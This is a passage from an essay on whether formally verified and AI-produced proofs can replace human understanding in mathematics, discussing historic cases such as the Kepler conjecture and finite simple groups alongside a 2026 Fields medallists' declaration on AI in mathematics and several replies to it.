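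The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of space. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that also depended on large computer calculations. After years of work, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check everything. The *Annals of Mathematics* still published it in 2005.

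People wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up more than ten thousand pages across hundreds of articles. Experts declared it complete in the early 1980s, but one part was missing until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in 2004, in about 1,200 pages. For two decades, mathematicians had used a theorem whose proof had a large hole, although filling it did not change the theorem.

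In all of these cases, specialists understood the strategy long before they had a formal check. Georges Gonthier completed the check of the four-color theorem in 2005, 29 years after the announcement. Hales and a large team completed theirs for the Kepler conjecture after 16 years, and Axiom's version for the classification came after about four decades. For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal check came first, within a day, when hardly anyone except Alpöge knew how the proof worked.

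#### The argument of 1979

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a formal check could not do the work of human readers. Their target was the idea of proving by formal logic that computer programs are correct:

1. Published proofs often contain errors, so the existence of a proof is not enough to make a theorem credible.
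2. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because people read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. Errors tend to surface along the way.
3. Formal proofs about programs are so long and tedious that nobody will do any of this with them.
4. Such proofs therefore cannot earn the same trust.

The history of the classification supports the second step, since specialists found the gap by going back over the work. But proof checkers are more reliable than the argument implies. A checker tests line 16 million as strictly as the first, and its acceptance of a proof is better evidence that the formal statement is true than most refereeing is.

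Much of the social process of checking proofs has moved to agreeing on definitions, rerunning other people's code and writing independent checkers. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis are still right about everything a checker doesn't check, including whether the statement proved is the intended one and what else the ideas are useful for.

### How much does understanding matter?

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians make progress by helping people understand and think about mathematics. He used the dispute over the four-color theorem as an example. He thought most people believed the theorem but wanted to know why it was true.

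Thurston also described a mistake he made as a young man. He quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but wrote them up in a form that others found hard to absorb. People left the field, partly because they thought he would soon leave nothing to prove. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into giving others the background they needed. Even without AI, then, someone who solves problems quickly can cause others to leave a field, and how that person explains the results makes a difference.

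*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn 2026) applies a similar view to AI. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for shortcuts that leave work for someone to do later. Henry Cohn thinks AI models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions, and often produce "math slop", which may be correct and even contain new ideas but is miserable to read. Human work often goes through such a stage too, but mathematicians try not to leave it in that state. The people who clean up after a discovery also get less credit than the person who made it.

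He points out that people who lack understanding are unlikely to ask the question whose answer would help them most. This matters for variants because, if he is right, a machine that answers exactly what people ask will often solve a less useful problem than the one they would have posed with more understanding.

Cohn's warning example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid, and notes that it has still had little impact because other mathematicians have not been able to understand it. Many specialists believe the proof has a real gap, so the Riemann proof fits his point better, because there is no serious doubt that it is correct.

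#### The declaration and the replies

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on AI in mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it nearly always required new ideas, which others then spent years simplifying until students could learn them. The medallists fear that companies using problems as benchmarks will produce answers faster than anyone can simplify them, and they object to announcements made too hastily to give earlier work proper credit.

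More than 7,000 people signed within a week. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who had helped explain the unit-distance disproof, did not sign, and he published his reasons on 17 September. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, links to his reasons and prints two other replies.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding gives mathematics its value but argues that what counts as understanding changes. No individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. In his view, formally verified machine proofs would add to their tools. He compares this to satellite navigation, which lets anyone find their position without the skills sailors once needed.

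This is a good defence of using the Riemann hypothesis in other proofs now. To rely on a theorem, a mathematician needs to know what it states and that it is true. The comparison with navigation is weaker. Most users don't know how satellite positioning works, but engineers do, and they can repair or extend it. In November, nobody except perhaps Alpöge understood the central estimate of the Riemann proof well enough to do the same.

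In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) questions whether mathematicians live up to the declaration, which describes students and ideas as their most precious resources. He cites the treatment of people whose work underlies the study of fluid equations. Universities refused Juliusz Schauder a post because of antisemitism, and prospective employers told Karen Uhlenbeck that people did not hire women. Pachter also points out that the medallists, who complain of rushed announcements, admitted to rushing their own. This is a reason to doubt that the profession, left to itself, will protect understanding as its goal, though it does not refute the claim that understanding should be the goal.

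M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich who wrote the other reply on the blog, makes a related complaint. He finds it odd to blame machines for producing results efficiently when universities have rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become very good at proving theorems but stay bad at the rest. The Riemann proof offers some early evidence. Within a week of the release, Rubinstein had written his guide with the help of three AI systems, and Sernau and colleagues had used Claude to shorten the Lean code. AI had sped up the work of digestion, but it had not yet produced an explanation of the central estimate that people could follow.
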